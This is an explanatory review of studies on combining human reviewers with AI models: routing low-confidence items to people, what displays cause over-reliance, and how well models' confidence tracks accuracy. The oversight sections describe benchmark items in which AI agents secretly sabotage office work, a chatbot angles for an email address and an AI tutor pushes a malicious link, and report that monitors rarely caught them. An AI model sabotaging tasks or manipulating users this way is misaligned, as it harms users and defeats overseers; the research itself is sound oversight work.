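The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports a similar result. Across more than 40,000 diagnoses, groups that combined doctors and AI models were more accurate than groups of doctors or AI models alone, because doctors and AI models made systematically different errors.

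On tasks closer to AI oversight, such as spotting deception or unsafe plans, Shi and colleagues found an error correlation of 0.41 between committees of three people and a model, and 0.60 between two models. The committees were right and the model was wrong on 12.7% of all items, so always choosing correctly between them would have raised accuracy from 65.3% to 78.0%. But practical rules for choosing gained almost nothing. Across 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and pairing, even the rule that happened to score best on the test items averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better member of the pair.

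Part of the reason may be that the 12.7% includes lucky guesses. The 0.41 is a correlation between the two parties' outcomes, each scored right or wrong, so it can't go straight into the formula. It also includes shared difficulty, since two parties with unrelated noise will still fail together on hard items. If every item were an equally hard choice between two answers, an outcome correlation of about 0.4 would correspond to a $\rho$ of about 0.6, and the best possible weighting would reach only about 66%. In that case, nobody could have identified most of the committee's useful answers in advance. The real tasks varied in difficulty, and some had more than two answers, so the true ceiling is probably higher than 66%. Still, how often people are right where the AI is wrong is a poor guide to how many of its errors they can correct.

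### When a less accurate AI is the better partner

A reviewer needs to know which of the AI's answers to replace. If the AI's confidence shows this clearly enough, it can make up for lower accuracy. Li and Steyvers derive this result for a reviewer who is equally sure of every answer. The reviewer's accuracy is $h$, the AI's is $\theta$, and $d$ is again the gap between the AI's confidence on right and wrong answers.

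The reviewer should override the AI whenever its confidence is below the point where it is right less often than $h$. The share of the AI's right answers that fall below this point is $\Phi(r)$, and the share of its wrong answers is $\Phi(r+d)$, where

$$r = \frac{\text{logit}(h)-\text{logit}(\theta)}{d}-\frac{d}{2}$$

and logit means log-odds. The pair's accuracy is then

$$\theta\,[1-\Phi(r)] + h\,[\theta\,\Phi(r) + (1-\theta)\,\Phi(r+d)]$$

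The first term is the AI's correct answers that the reviewer accepts. The second is the answers that the reviewer overrides and gets right, at the reviewer's usual accuracy.

A reviewer who is right 55% of the time can reach 77.3% accuracy when paired with an AI that is also right 55% of the time but has an AUC of 0.99. To do so, the reviewer should override 5% of the AI's right answers and 95% of its wrong ones. The accepted answers contribute 52.3 percentage points and the overridden ones 25.0. With an AI that is right 66% of the time but has an AUC of 0.76, the same reviewer would reach only 70.6%.

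Li and Steyvers tested the idea with 110 people, who watched colored dots fall down a screen and judged which of four colors was most common. Each person answered alone, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, and could then revise. After each of the 100 trials, they learned the right answer. Their average accuracy before advice was 55%, which is the value of $h$ used in the formula above to calculate the table's predictions.

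| AI accuracy | AI's AUC | Predicted accuracy with advice | Observed accuracy with advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 66% | 0.50 | 66% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 71% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 76% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 82% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 77% | 78% |

The AI with 55% accuracy was a better partner than all but one of the AIs with 66% accuracy (p < 0.05 for each comparison), and it matched the other. People came surprisingly close to the predictions, although an ideal reviewer could do even better by using the way real confidence varies from item to item.

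An AUC of 0.99 is much higher than language models usually reach on hard tasks. On Shi and colleagues' oversight tasks, the two models' stated confidence had AUCs of 0.73 and 0.68. The benefit of discrimination also shrinks as the AI's accuracy advantage over the reviewer grows. A reviewer who is right 60% of the time should override a model only on answers that are less than 60% likely to be right, and a strong model may give few such answers or may not flag them. If the reviewer is only guessing, Li and Steyvers find that only the AI's accuracy matters.

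### What happened when people made the final decision

Most of these gains came from a formula that combined the answers. The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues tests what happens when people see the AI's output and combine the answers themselves. It covers 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, nearly all with AI systems now several generations old.

On average, humans and AI working together did slightly worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23 standard deviations, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07), but better than the human alone (g = 0.64). In tasks where people chose between set options, as reviewers usually do, the average loss against the better of the two was 0.27. Tasks that involved creating content showed an average gain of 0.19, which was not statistically significant.

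The age of the systems doesn't seem to explain the loss. *Confirmation bias*, a 2025 paper on AI oversight, points out that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in either direction in the studies from 2022 and 2023. But the same group's successor analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), which includes newer generative systems, again found a loss relative to the better party (g = −0.35, from 171 comparisons).

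Humans and AI together did better than either alone when the humans were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

Equality bias alone wouldn't produce this pattern if the gaps in ability were equally large in both directions, because the formula for equal weighting gives the same result whichever party is stronger. A reviewer who favors their own opinion does produce it. The table shows the pair's sensitivity relative to the better party's when one party is twice as sensitive as the other and $\rho$ is 0.3.

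| Weighting | Human twice as sensitive | AI twice as sensitive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | −7% | −7% |
| Three to one in favor of the human | +2% | −27% |
| Best | +2% | +2% |

Giving one's own opinion three times the weight of the other's is almost ideal when the stronger party does it, but makes the joint decision much worse when the weaker party does. In nearly all of the experiments a human made the final decision, so the human's habits determined the weights. The formula predicts the opposite asymmetry if the AI makes the final decision and favors its own answers. The meta-analysis can't test this because it includes so few systems in which the final decision wasn't the human's.

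Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a different reason, which is that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. They illustrate it with two tasks from the same study, in both of which the AI alone was right 73% of the time. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and the combination 69%. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and the combination 90%.

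Equality bias could still play a part, because the gap between the stronger and weaker party differs greatly between these two examples. If we treat both tasks as two-way choices with independent errors, the weaker party has about 0.2 times the stronger one's sensitivity in the hotel task and 0.7 times in the bird task. Compared with the stronger party alone, equal weighting should then lower accuracy in the hotel task, to 70%, and raise it in the bird task, to 85%. The hotel result matches this prediction almost exactly. The bird result is better than even the best weighting would give (86%), perhaps because people recognized some birds with near certainty and knew that they had.

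Equality bias could explain some of the asymmetry if, across all the studies, AIs tended to outperform humans by wider margins than humans outperformed AIs. Separating the bias from the effect of who decides would require studies in which the two margins are equal.

### Whether reviewers need feedback

In Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis, showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference. Li and Steyvers found that confidence had a large effect when it distinguished well between right and wrong answers, but their participants could learn what it meant because they saw the right answer after every trial. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the studies in the meta-analysis lacked such feedback.

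Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with feedback, and the typical experiment had a single session with 30 trials and no practice. The average effect of combining human and AI, compared with the better of the two alone, was −0.17 in studies without feedback and 0.12 in studies with it. The estimated difference was 0.34, with a 95% interval from −0.01 to 0.69. The Bayes factor was 2.36, so the data were a little more than twice as likely if feedback mattered as if it didn't, which is weak evidence.

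The evidence for a role of feedback was stronger when the AI explained its answers. The average effect was 0.30 with explanations and feedback, and −0.31 with explanations alone (Bayes factor 21). Berger and colleagues argue that an explanation helps only if people can find out when to believe it. That is plausible, but only 24 of the 370 effects came from conditions with both explanations and feedback. None of the studies assigned some people to receive feedback and others to go without, so the studies that gave it may have differed in other ways. Controlling one at a time for the characteristics that Vaccaro and colleagues had recorded did not change the direction of the results.

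Bahrami and colleagues seem to have found the opposite in human pairs. In their fourth experiment, 11 pairs received no feedback on their answers but still outperformed their better member. The two findings are compatible if feedback matters mainly for learning how much weight each party deserves. Two people with similar eyesight hardly need to learn this, because equal weights are close to the best ones, and they can work out in conversation what "fairly sure" means. A reviewer and an AI, however, may differ a lot in ability, their errors may overlap to an unknown degree, and the AI's stated confidence may not mean the same thing as a person's.

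But feedback isn't enough on its own. The dyads with a large and constant gap in ability received it on every trial and still did worse than their better member. When the gap is only 10 percentage points, the 30 trials of a typical experiment are also too few to show reliably which party is better. In most oversight work there is no right answer to show the reviewer after each item, so the feedback would have to come from a separate set of items that someone has already checked.

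## Human review of AI outputs: two oversight experiments

Many of the human-AI results so far come from tasks using photographs, colored dots or hotel reviews. Two experiments tested the same ideas on work closer to real oversight. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind had people and an AI check facts in chatbot answers. Combining their judgments raised accuracy from 87.7% for the AI alone to as much as 91.3%. Xu and colleagues tried a wider and harder mix of tasks and found a gain of 0.4 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero.

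Both groups used confidence-based routing and tested whether people rating the low-confidence items do better when they can see some of the AI's work.

### The arithmetic of routing

Jain and colleagues took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot gave to users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labeled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label counted as the truth.

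The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers trained on human fact-checks. It split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, copied relevant quotations, assessed each claim and then judged the sentence as a whole.

To measure the AI rater's confidence, the researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence. They threw out runs that broke the required format, which left about 33 on average, and took the majority verdict as the AI's answer. Its confidence was the share of the remaining runs that gave that answer. For example, if 20 of 33 runs end in "accurate", the AI's answer is "accurate" with 61% confidence. The figure can't fall below 50% because there are only two verdicts. It was fairly well calibrated, but an error that the rater makes on every run still gets 100% confidence.

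The human raters were members of the public who could search the web. Individually, they were right 75.1% of the time. The majority vote of the five or six people who rated each sentence was right 80.6% of the time (an appendix gives 84.7%). The AI was more accurate than either overall, but not on every kind of sentence. The table splits the sentences at a confidence of 0.62, and its first row is calculated from the other two.

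| AI's confidence | Sentences | AI accuracy | Human majority accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Above 0.62 | 1,638 | 92.3% | 82.2% |
| 0.62 or below | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| All | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |

Sending the 280 low-confidence sentences to people changes the total accuracy by

$$\text{gain} = \text{share sent to people} \times (\text{human accuracy} - \text{AI accuracy on that share})$$

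which is $0.146 \times 10.8 = 1.6$ percentage points, or about 30 more sentences right. This brings the total to 89.3%, significantly above the AI alone (p = 0.012).

Routing worked here because the sentences that were hard for the AI were only somewhat harder for people. From the first row to the second, the AI's accuracy falls by 32 points and the human majority's falls by 11. If both had fallen by 32 points, the AI would still have been more accurate than the human majority on the 280 sentences, and no threshold would have helped.

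The researchers picked 0.62 because it gave nearly the best result on these same sentences, which probably makes the gain look slightly too large. But a range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone, so the result doesn't depend on choosing exactly 0.62.

### What the reviewer sees

On the 280 sentences, the AI is less accurate than the people it might assist, but it could still help them if its searches turned up something useful. Jain and colleagues tested this with ten separate groups of about 72 people each. One group worked without help, and each of the others saw a different selection of the AI's output. The unaided group was right on 71.3% of the sentences the AI got right and 61.5% of those it got wrong. The table compares the other groups with these figures.

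| What people saw | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations ("evidence") | Better (79.3%) | No clear change (64.0%) |
| Evidence and reasoning, with or without confidence | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict only | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse (p = 0.042) |
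| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | Better (86%) | Worse (p < 0.001) |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | Better (84%) | Worse (p < 0.001) |
| Two full outputs arguing opposite verdicts ("debate") | No clear change | No clear change |

Showing people the AI's verdict with its reasoning or a confidence figure led them to over-rely on the AI, despite an on-screen warning that the verdict could be wrong. Showing evidence without a verdict helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong.

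The AI was right on about 169 of the 280 sentences and wrong on the other 111. The next table gives the expected results, in numbers of sentences, for one person who rates all 280. The 50 in the last row is inferred from that group's overall accuracy.

| Display | AI's right answers kept (of 169) | AI's errors corrected (of 111) | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No help | 121 | 68 | 67.3% |
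| Evidence | 134 | 71 | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 146 | 50 | 69.8% |

Evidence helped mainly by stopping people from overruling the AI when it was right, and it hardly increased the number of AI errors they caught. With the verdict and reasoning, people kept even more of the AI's right answers but corrected about 18 fewer of its errors.

People who saw the AI's verdict could tell good advice from bad to some extent. Compared with the group that worked alone, they disagreed with the AI about 50% less often where it was right and about 25% less often where it was wrong. But on sentences where the AI was wrong 40% of the time, this wasn't enough for a significant improvement.

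The case that verdicts cause harm is stronger than the case that quotations help. The evidence display, which showed quotations, was the only one that significantly raised average accuracy (p = 0.023). If none of the nine displays had any effect, there would still be roughly a one in five chance of at least one p-value that low. The evidence display also significantly outperformed only two of the others, the debate and the verdict with confidence.

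The debate did worst, at 64.9%, although this wasn't significantly below the unassisted group. People had to read twice as much text as with any other display, and the researchers had not trained the AI to argue both sides. They suspect that many people ignored the debate.

People might over-rely on the AI just to save effort, so the researchers also offered some groups double pay for reaching 80% accuracy. The bonus seems to have made some difference, since unassisted people who were offered it correctly judged 67.1% of the cases the AI got wrong, compared with 61.4% without it (p = 0.049). But among people offered the bonus, those who saw the evidence, reasoning and verdict still did much worse on these cases than those who had no assistance (p < 0.001).

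### Practice changes which help is useful

To test routing and evidence together, Jain and colleagues collected enough further ratings to take a majority vote on each sentence. When raters were shown evidence, the majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. The formula above gives a gain of 3.5 points over the AI alone, and they report a total of 91.3%.

They compare this with the 89.3% from unassisted people, but the display probably doesn't account for all of the difference. The 89.3% came from the first wave of raters, who were new to the task, while the later ratings came from a pool that included everyone who had already taken part. In the fairer comparison, where all groups worked during the same period, evidence raised individual accuracy on the 280 sentences by 6 points. This is equivalent to 0.9 points on the full set, about half of the reported difference.

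A third wave of ratings supports this reading. Unassisted individuals were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%, and on 74.1% of the 280 hard ones, up from 67.3% in the second wave. Routing to unassisted majorities now gave 90.3% accuracy, practically the same as the 90.5% with evidence added.

The full display, which showed evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence, now lowered individual accuracy on the hard sentences from 74.1% to 70.0% (p = 0.004). In the second wave, the same display had made no significant difference overall.

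Jain and colleagues attribute the improvement between waves to practice, including practice on other teams' fact-checking tasks. Selection may also explain some of it, since people who are good at a task may be more likely to return to it. Either way, better reviewers added about a point to the routed total without help from the AI, roughly as much as the evidence display had added for less practiced reviewers.

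All of these gains depended on routing. When people rated every sentence, even with assistance, they did not beat the AI alone, because the AI was so accurate on the 1,638 sentences where it was confident.

### A harder mix of tasks

Xu and colleagues used 1,586 items from eight datasets, including graduate-level science questions, facts to look up on the web, logic puzzles and questions about long stories. In three of the datasets, people read a conversation or a record of an AI agent's work and judged whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. The researchers set aside 40% of the items to tune the routing rules and tested the rules on the other 952.

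GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, was right on 68.9% of the test items, while majority votes of three lay raters were right on 49.9%. The best routing rule reached 69.3%, or four more right answers out of 952 than GPT-5-mini. The researchers estimate that an experiment of this size would detect a true gain that small only 5.4% of the time, hardly more often than it would show a gain where none existed.

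The raters were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the items. Given the 19-point gap in accuracy, the model must have been right and the raters wrong on about 28%. So when exactly one side was right, it was the model about three times out of four. A useful routing rule would have to find the minority of disagreements where the human answer should be used.

The model's confidence was a poor guide to whether its answers were right, especially in the deception datasets. The researchers computed confidence in 39 different ways, and on the 306 deception transcripts none of them separated right answers from wrong ones noticeably better than chance (AUC of about 0.5). However, many of the methods need repeated answers to the same item, and only 30 of the transcripts had them.

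The main problem was a dataset in which an agent does office work and may secretly commit sabotage. The model judged only 59% of these cases correctly but stayed highly confident. When confidence is unrelated to accuracy, the low-confidence items are effectively a random sample, so sending them to people who are less accurate overall lowers the combined accuracy.

The raters could help detect deception. In one dataset, they noticed a chatbot steering the conversation to get a researcher's email address, while the model was better at spotting suspicious links. A rule based on the type of threat might have used this difference, but the model's confidence didn't reflect it.

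Xu and colleagues also tried two kinds of assistance on 122 test items where the model had low confidence. In the first, people saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about level with the model's 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 points where the model was right (p = 0.006) and 5.3 points where it was wrong (p = 0.21).

On the items the model got wrong, people did no worse with the suggestions than without them, so the researchers' term for this pattern, over-reliance, is too strong. The difference between the two gains is also uncertain, since their confidence intervals overlap substantially. The results do show that people got little help catching errors, which is what an overseer most needs.

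In the second kind of assistance, the model split each question into about nine smaller ones, answered those it was confident about and left the others to the person. This seemed to help with questions that require several separate facts, but every final answer on the 17 deception items was wrong. In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The model broke this item into ten questions about gardening, so nobody had to consider whether the tutor was suspicious.

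### Why the gains were so different

In both experiments, the AI did badly on items where confidence was low. People did better than the AI on those items only in the first experiment.

| | Fact-checking | Mixed tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI alone, all items | 87.7% | 68.9% |
| Human majority, all items | 80.6% | 49.9% |
| AI alone, low-confidence items | 60.5% | 37.7% |
| Human majority, low-confidence items | 71.3% | 35.2% |
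| Effect of sending all of these to people | +30 right answers | −3 right answers |

Xu and colleagues avoided the small loss in the last row by using more selective rules, which kept the model's answer on at least 93% of all items.

The type of question probably explains much of the contrast. The fact-checkers chose between two verdicts, so when the AI had very low confidence, it was not much better than a coin toss, and people only had to beat that. Many of the mixed tasks had up to eleven options or an open answer. Some were also far too hard for lay raters. Neither the model nor the human majority correctly answered any of the 11 low-confidence items from one collection of expert-level questions.

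In the second experiment, GPT-5-mini was right on 86.7% of the 180 questions about facts that people could look up on the web, and routing raised this to 88.3%. This is nearly the same starting accuracy and the same gain as in the first experiment, on fact-checking. The gain is only three questions, so it could easily be chance, but it fits the idea that routing works when people have an independent way to find the answer.

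Jain and colleagues chose their threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, while Xu and colleagues tuned theirs on separate items. The fact-checking study also had more raters per item, which makes a majority vote more accurate. In addition, a single threshold is easier to set for one task than for eight.

### How well the dyad models fit

In the dyad models, partners who share what they saw do at least as well as partners who share only how confident they are. Showing a reviewer the evidence is like sharing what one saw, and showing a verdict with a percentage is like sharing confidence. This comparison is an interpretation, since neither experiment was designed to test the dyad models.

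The comparison does not hold up under closer examination, although the results are in the expected order. Unpracticed raters did better with evidence (73.3%) than without help (67.3%), and significantly better than with a verdict and a confidence figure.

The complete search results made no difference on their own, which suggests that sharing more of the signal was not what mattered. People improved only when the AI had also picked out the relevant quotations. That selection is already a judgment, and it may hint at the AI's verdict.

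Evidence also differs from a partner's visual impression because other people can inspect it. A reviewer can open the source, read around the quotation and reach a different conclusion. This is closer to the case where one partner finds a decisive document and shows it to the other.

The confidence display is a poor match for the confidence-sharing model for another reason. In the model, a partner whose confidence is barely above 50% has almost no influence on the joint answer. The AI's confidence was 62% or less on every sentence in the comparison, so people who used the figure as the model assumes would have kept their own answer unless they were nearly guessing. Instead, seeing the AI's verdict with its low percentage made them worse at catching its errors. Routing had also removed the sentences on which the AI was confident, so people had little chance to benefit from differences in its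 confidence.

The models better explain why the full display hurt the practiced raters. If the 280 sentences are treated as equally hard choices between two answers, the AI, which was 60.5% accurate, has 0.59 times the sensitivity of an unpracticed rater and 0.41 times that of a practiced one. Unassisted people did somewhat better where the AI was right, which corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.17. At that correlation, equal weighting helps only if the weaker party has more than 0.53 times the stronger one's sensitivity, and the AI falls below that threshold when paired with a practiced rater.

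So giving the AI equal weight should help unpracticed raters slightly, from 67.3% to 68.0%, and lower practiced raters from 74.1% to 72.4%. The full display had no significant effect on unpracticed raters and lowered practiced raters to 70.0%, a drop in the predicted direction but larger than the model predicts. The result is compatible with equality bias, but a test with only one AI can't establish it.

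### Stronger models and trained reviewers

In October 2026, Shi and colleagues published a follow-up on 3,957 safety-related items with two stronger models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. They tested routing and two kinds of assistance. Routing gained about a point in a few combinations but nothing on average.

They adapted both kinds from the second experiment. One showed people three possible answers with reasons, in random order and without the model's confidence. The other split the task into smaller questions. The table gives the accuracy of three-person committees on the items the models got wrong.

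| Assistance | Unassisted | Assisted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three suggested answers (Sonnet) | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Smaller questions (Gemini) | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Here people corrected fewer errors than they would have alone. Their accuracy rose by 7.3 and 11.5 points on items that the models got right, so total accuracy changed little and the loss didn't show in it. In one task, committees decided whether a household robot should carry out a plan. When the plan was unsafe, unassisted committees judged correctly 89.7% of the time, compared with 81.2% and 84.9% for assisted committees.

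Hiding the model's ranking and confidence therefore did not prevent over-reliance, and offering alternatives did little to prevent it either. On a lie-detection dataset, when the model's top answer was wrong but another suggestion was right, people who picked one of the suggestions chose the right one only 11% of the time. The model had usually already answered the smaller questions. On a dataset about cultural knowledge, it answered 96% of them, which left people with little to do except check its answers.

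The comparison isn't a proper experiment, because the researchers can't show that they assigned people to the conditions at random. On two of the eight datasets, the assistants also lacked web search, which the models they were compared with had, so some of the decline may come from worse suggestions.

In the same study, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times on each of 39 unsafe robot tasks, while the human committee correctly refused. The routing rule compared the level of agreement within each side's answers and chose the AI's answer in a tie, so it never used the committee's correct answers.

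Reviewers with relevant training may do better. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) had 66 law students check debt-collection cases against seven legal requirements. After 80 minutes of training, each student reviewed 12 cases. A random half had an assistant based on GPT-4.1, which showed a verdict for each requirement and an explanation with quotations linked to the relevant page of the case file.

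Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than students without it and took 25.9% less time. In the fact-checking experiment, every display made people slower. The assisted students averaged about 93.7% accuracy across the requirements, compared with 92.7% for the assistant alone and 88.4% for students without it. They beat both on six of the seven requirements, but the researchers did not show that their small lead over the assistant was more than chance.

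Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. The number of valid items that students wrongly rejected fell from about 140 to about 75 (calculated from the published results), while the number of real defects they caught rose from 67 to 75 out of 89. The students also caught most of the assistant's errors, although they accepted a few that unassisted students had avoided.

The legal assistant was right far more often than the fact-checker was on its 280 hardest sentences, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the finding that verdicts do harm. In the fact-checking experiment, adding evidence, reasoning and a verdict raised accuracy by 14.7 points where the AI was right and lowered it by about 16.5 where it was wrong. Adding evidence alone raised accuracy by 8 points where the AI was right and by 2.5 where it was wrong. If these effects stayed the same at other levels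 of AI accuracy, showing all three would produce higher accuracy than showing evidence alone whenever the AI was right more than about 74% of the time.

That calculation is speculative, since the effects would probably change with the task and the reviewer. But it suggests that what reviewers see should depend on which items reach them. A court that has to review every case may benefit from seeing the AI's verdicts with precise citations, while a reviewer who receives only the cases where the AI is unsure may do better with the evidence alone. Someone who mainly needs to catch rare errors could also prefer the evidence alone even when the AI's accuracy is well above 74%, because that figure gives every right answer equal weight.

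Checking also takes time, even for experts. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company where AI writes code faster than people can review it. Using AI to help with reviews was not associated with less difficulty keeping up. The survey didn't measure how accurate the reviews were.

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI-written reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. One scientist thought an AI reviewer had correctly spotted a missing check in a paper's code, but admitted to not having read all the code, so couldn't rule out that the check was somewhere else.

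## What readers make of a model's stated confidence

Reviewers who can't check all of a model's outputs have to decide which ones to examine closely. The model's stated confidence is an obvious guide, but it helps only if they interpret it correctly. Two people making a decision together also have to interpret each other's confidence, and the way they communicate can determine whether sharing it helps or harms them.

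### How pairs of people communicate confidence

In their 2012 experiments, Bahrami and colleagues tested pairs in which one member always saw noisier displays. The pairs who talked did worse than their better member. Another 15 pairs with the same handicap communicated only by moving a marker one to five steps from the middle of a line. These pairs did not differ significantly from their better member (p = 0.17), and they did better relative to that member than the pairs who talked (p = 0.014).

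Between partners with equally clear displays, talking worked best.

| How equal partners communicated | Pairs | Gain over the better member |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Talking only | 15 | Clear (p < 0.0001) |
| Scale only | 15 | Marginal (p = 0.064) |
| Talking and scale | 15 | Present (p = 0.026), but smaller than with talking only (p = 0.016) |
| Neither | 14 | None |

Bahrami and colleagues suspect that turning a feeling of confidence into a marker position takes mental effort, and that this effort interfered with the conversation. The comparison is imperfect because two of the four groups came from the 2010 experiments.

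They also suggest that the scale protected unequal pairs because people who talk instead tend to assume that their partner's opinion is as reliable as their own. Frith (2012), in *The role of metacognition in human social interactions*, adds that the scale isolates partners more from each other and so weakens this assumption. But the scale can't have removed the assumption altogether, because partners in the 2015 experiments on equality bias used the same kind of scale and still gave the two opinions nearly equal weight.

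Partners who talk have to build their own scale of confidence. Frith describes how one Danish pair settled on phrases from "sure" and "almost sure" down to "totally unsure", while another used "saw it well", "think I saw it" and "couldn't see". The faster a pair settled on a small set of such phrases, the more its joint decisions improved on those of its better member. These examples come from the recordings behind Fusaroli and colleagues' *Coming to Terms* (2012), which found that only shared vocabulary relevant to the task was associated with better joint decisions. Copying a partner's language in general brought no benefit.

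Fusaroli and Tylén (2015), in *Investigating Conversational Dynamics*, explain the benefit with an example. If one partner is "almost sure" the second display was the right one and the other "thinks" it was the first, neither can easily tell who is more certain.

Their own results complicate this explanation. In the conversations of 16 pairs, they measured partners' reuse of each other's words and the repetition of word patterns across the whole conversation, regardless of who was speaking. The whole-conversation patterns accounted for about 45% of the variation in how much pairs gained, compared with 25% for partners' reuse of each other's words. Adding reuse to the whole-conversation patterns didn't improve the prediction. A shared vocabulary may therefore be just one part of an efficient routine, in which, for example, one partner reports what they saw and the other decides.

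These percentages are rough because they come from only 16 pairs. The cause is also unclear, because partners of similar ability gain more from working together anyway and may find it easier to settle on the same phrases.

Learning a partner's confidence scale takes time but doesn't seem to require knowing who was right. According to Frith, pairs without feedback improved more slowly, but in their second session of 128 trials they gained as much as pairs with feedback.

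Both partners in these studies were human, but if the findings carry over to models, readers need a confidence scale whose meaning stays the same long enough for them to learn it. A percentage may not provide this, because "80%" can mean different things when it comes from two models, or from one model asked in two ways. A reader who sees only a number also can't work out shared phrases for confidence with the model.

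### What a model's confidence figure measures

Developers can get a confidence figure from a language model in several ways.

| Method | How it works | What it measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stated number | The model writes a figure such as "80%" | What the model writes when asked how sure it is |
| Stated words | The model writes a phrase such as "I'm not sure" | The same, on a vaguer scale |
| Agreement among samples | The developer asks the same question many times and counts the answers | How consistently the model gives its most common answer |
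| Token probabilities | The developer reads the probabilities the model assigns to possible next pieces of text, called tokens | How strongly the model favors one answer over the alternatives |

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured models' confidence from token probabilities. For multiple-choice questions, they rescaled the probabilities of the letters A to D to add up to 100%. If a model gives "A" a probability of 0.36 and the other three letters 0.24 in total, its confidence in A is 0.36/0.60, or 60%. For open questions, they had the model answer, asked it whether that answer was true or false, and compared the probabilities of those two replies, a method known as pTrue.

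A model's confidence, whether stated or read from its internal probabilities, may differ from the chance that its answer is right. The model generates a stated figure as text, like the rest of its answer. Steyvers and colleagues cite earlier research in which stated confidence was less accurate than confidence read from internal probabilities. Chatbot users normally see only stated confidence.

In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how far models' stated confidence can be from their actual accuracy. They combined facts from Wikidata, a public database, into 10,000 reasoning questions that the models were unlikely to have seen in training. Five models answered each question and stated how likely they were to be right. The last two columns of the table come from straight lines the researchers fitted to each model's answers.

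| Model | Answers right | Average stated confidence | Right when stating 100% | Right when stating 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 35% | 94% | 43% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 94% | 80% | 54% |
| o1 | 73% | 95% | 86% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 63% | 86% | 83% | 68% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 61% | 94% | 65% | 58% |

The models overestimated their accuracy by 22 to 59 percentage points. GPT-3.5 and o1 stated almost the same average confidence, although o1 was right twice as often, so a reader couldn't have used stated confidence to choose between them. People who answered a sample of the same questions were right 66% of the time and estimated 70%.

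GPT-4o was right much more often when it stated 100% confidence than when it stated 90%, so a large difference in accuracy appeared as a small difference at the top of the scale. However, its confidence explained only about 7% of the variation in whether its answers were right. Relabelling the scale to match its actual accuracy would therefore fix the calibration, but its confidence would remain a weak guide to which answers were right.

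These models date from early 2025 or before, so the size of the gap probably doesn't apply to current ones. The AUCs that Shi and colleagues found for newer models don't show whether it does, because AUC measures discrimination, not calibration.

### What readers infer from an explanation

Many answers come with an explanation but no confidence figure, so readers have to guess how confident the model is. They tend to assume a machine is more confident than a person who behaves the same way. Steyvers and colleagues tested how well such guesses predict whether the model is right. In their first experiment, 122 people each saw 40 questions with a model's answers and its usual explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers chose questions that covered the full range of the models' confidence, so the models were right on only 50% to 63% of them.

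| Model and questions | AUC of the model's own confidence | AUC of readers' estimates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, short trivia answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but readers of the explanations did only a little better than chance. Readers also overestimated how often the models were right. On the multiple-choice questions, people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were not significantly better at judging the answers.

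In the second experiment, 179 other people saw explanations that opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Some contained only that statement, and others added a short or long reason. For GPT-3.5, the long version had a median of 115 words and the short one 34. Readers adjusted their estimates to the wording, but they also trusted longer explanations more, even though the extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation, which isn't a meaningful difference.

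Steyvers and colleagues suggest, but did not test, two reasons why models write more confidently than their internal probabilities warrant. Developers train models on human preferences, and people prefer long, detailed explanations. Also, once a model has produced an answer, text that supports the answer may be the most likely to follow.

Wording that matches the model's confidence can narrow the gap. The researchers had assigned the three levels of wording without regard to the model's confidence, then picked out the cases where the two happened to match. In these cases, readers' estimates were better calibrated and discriminated better than with the usual explanations. The benefit might be larger in practice, because these readers also saw many explanations whose wording didn't match, so they had little reason to learn that "not sure" was informative.

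Knowing when to distrust the model still didn't improve people's own answers. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Most participants lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one.

### What happens when people see the model's confidence

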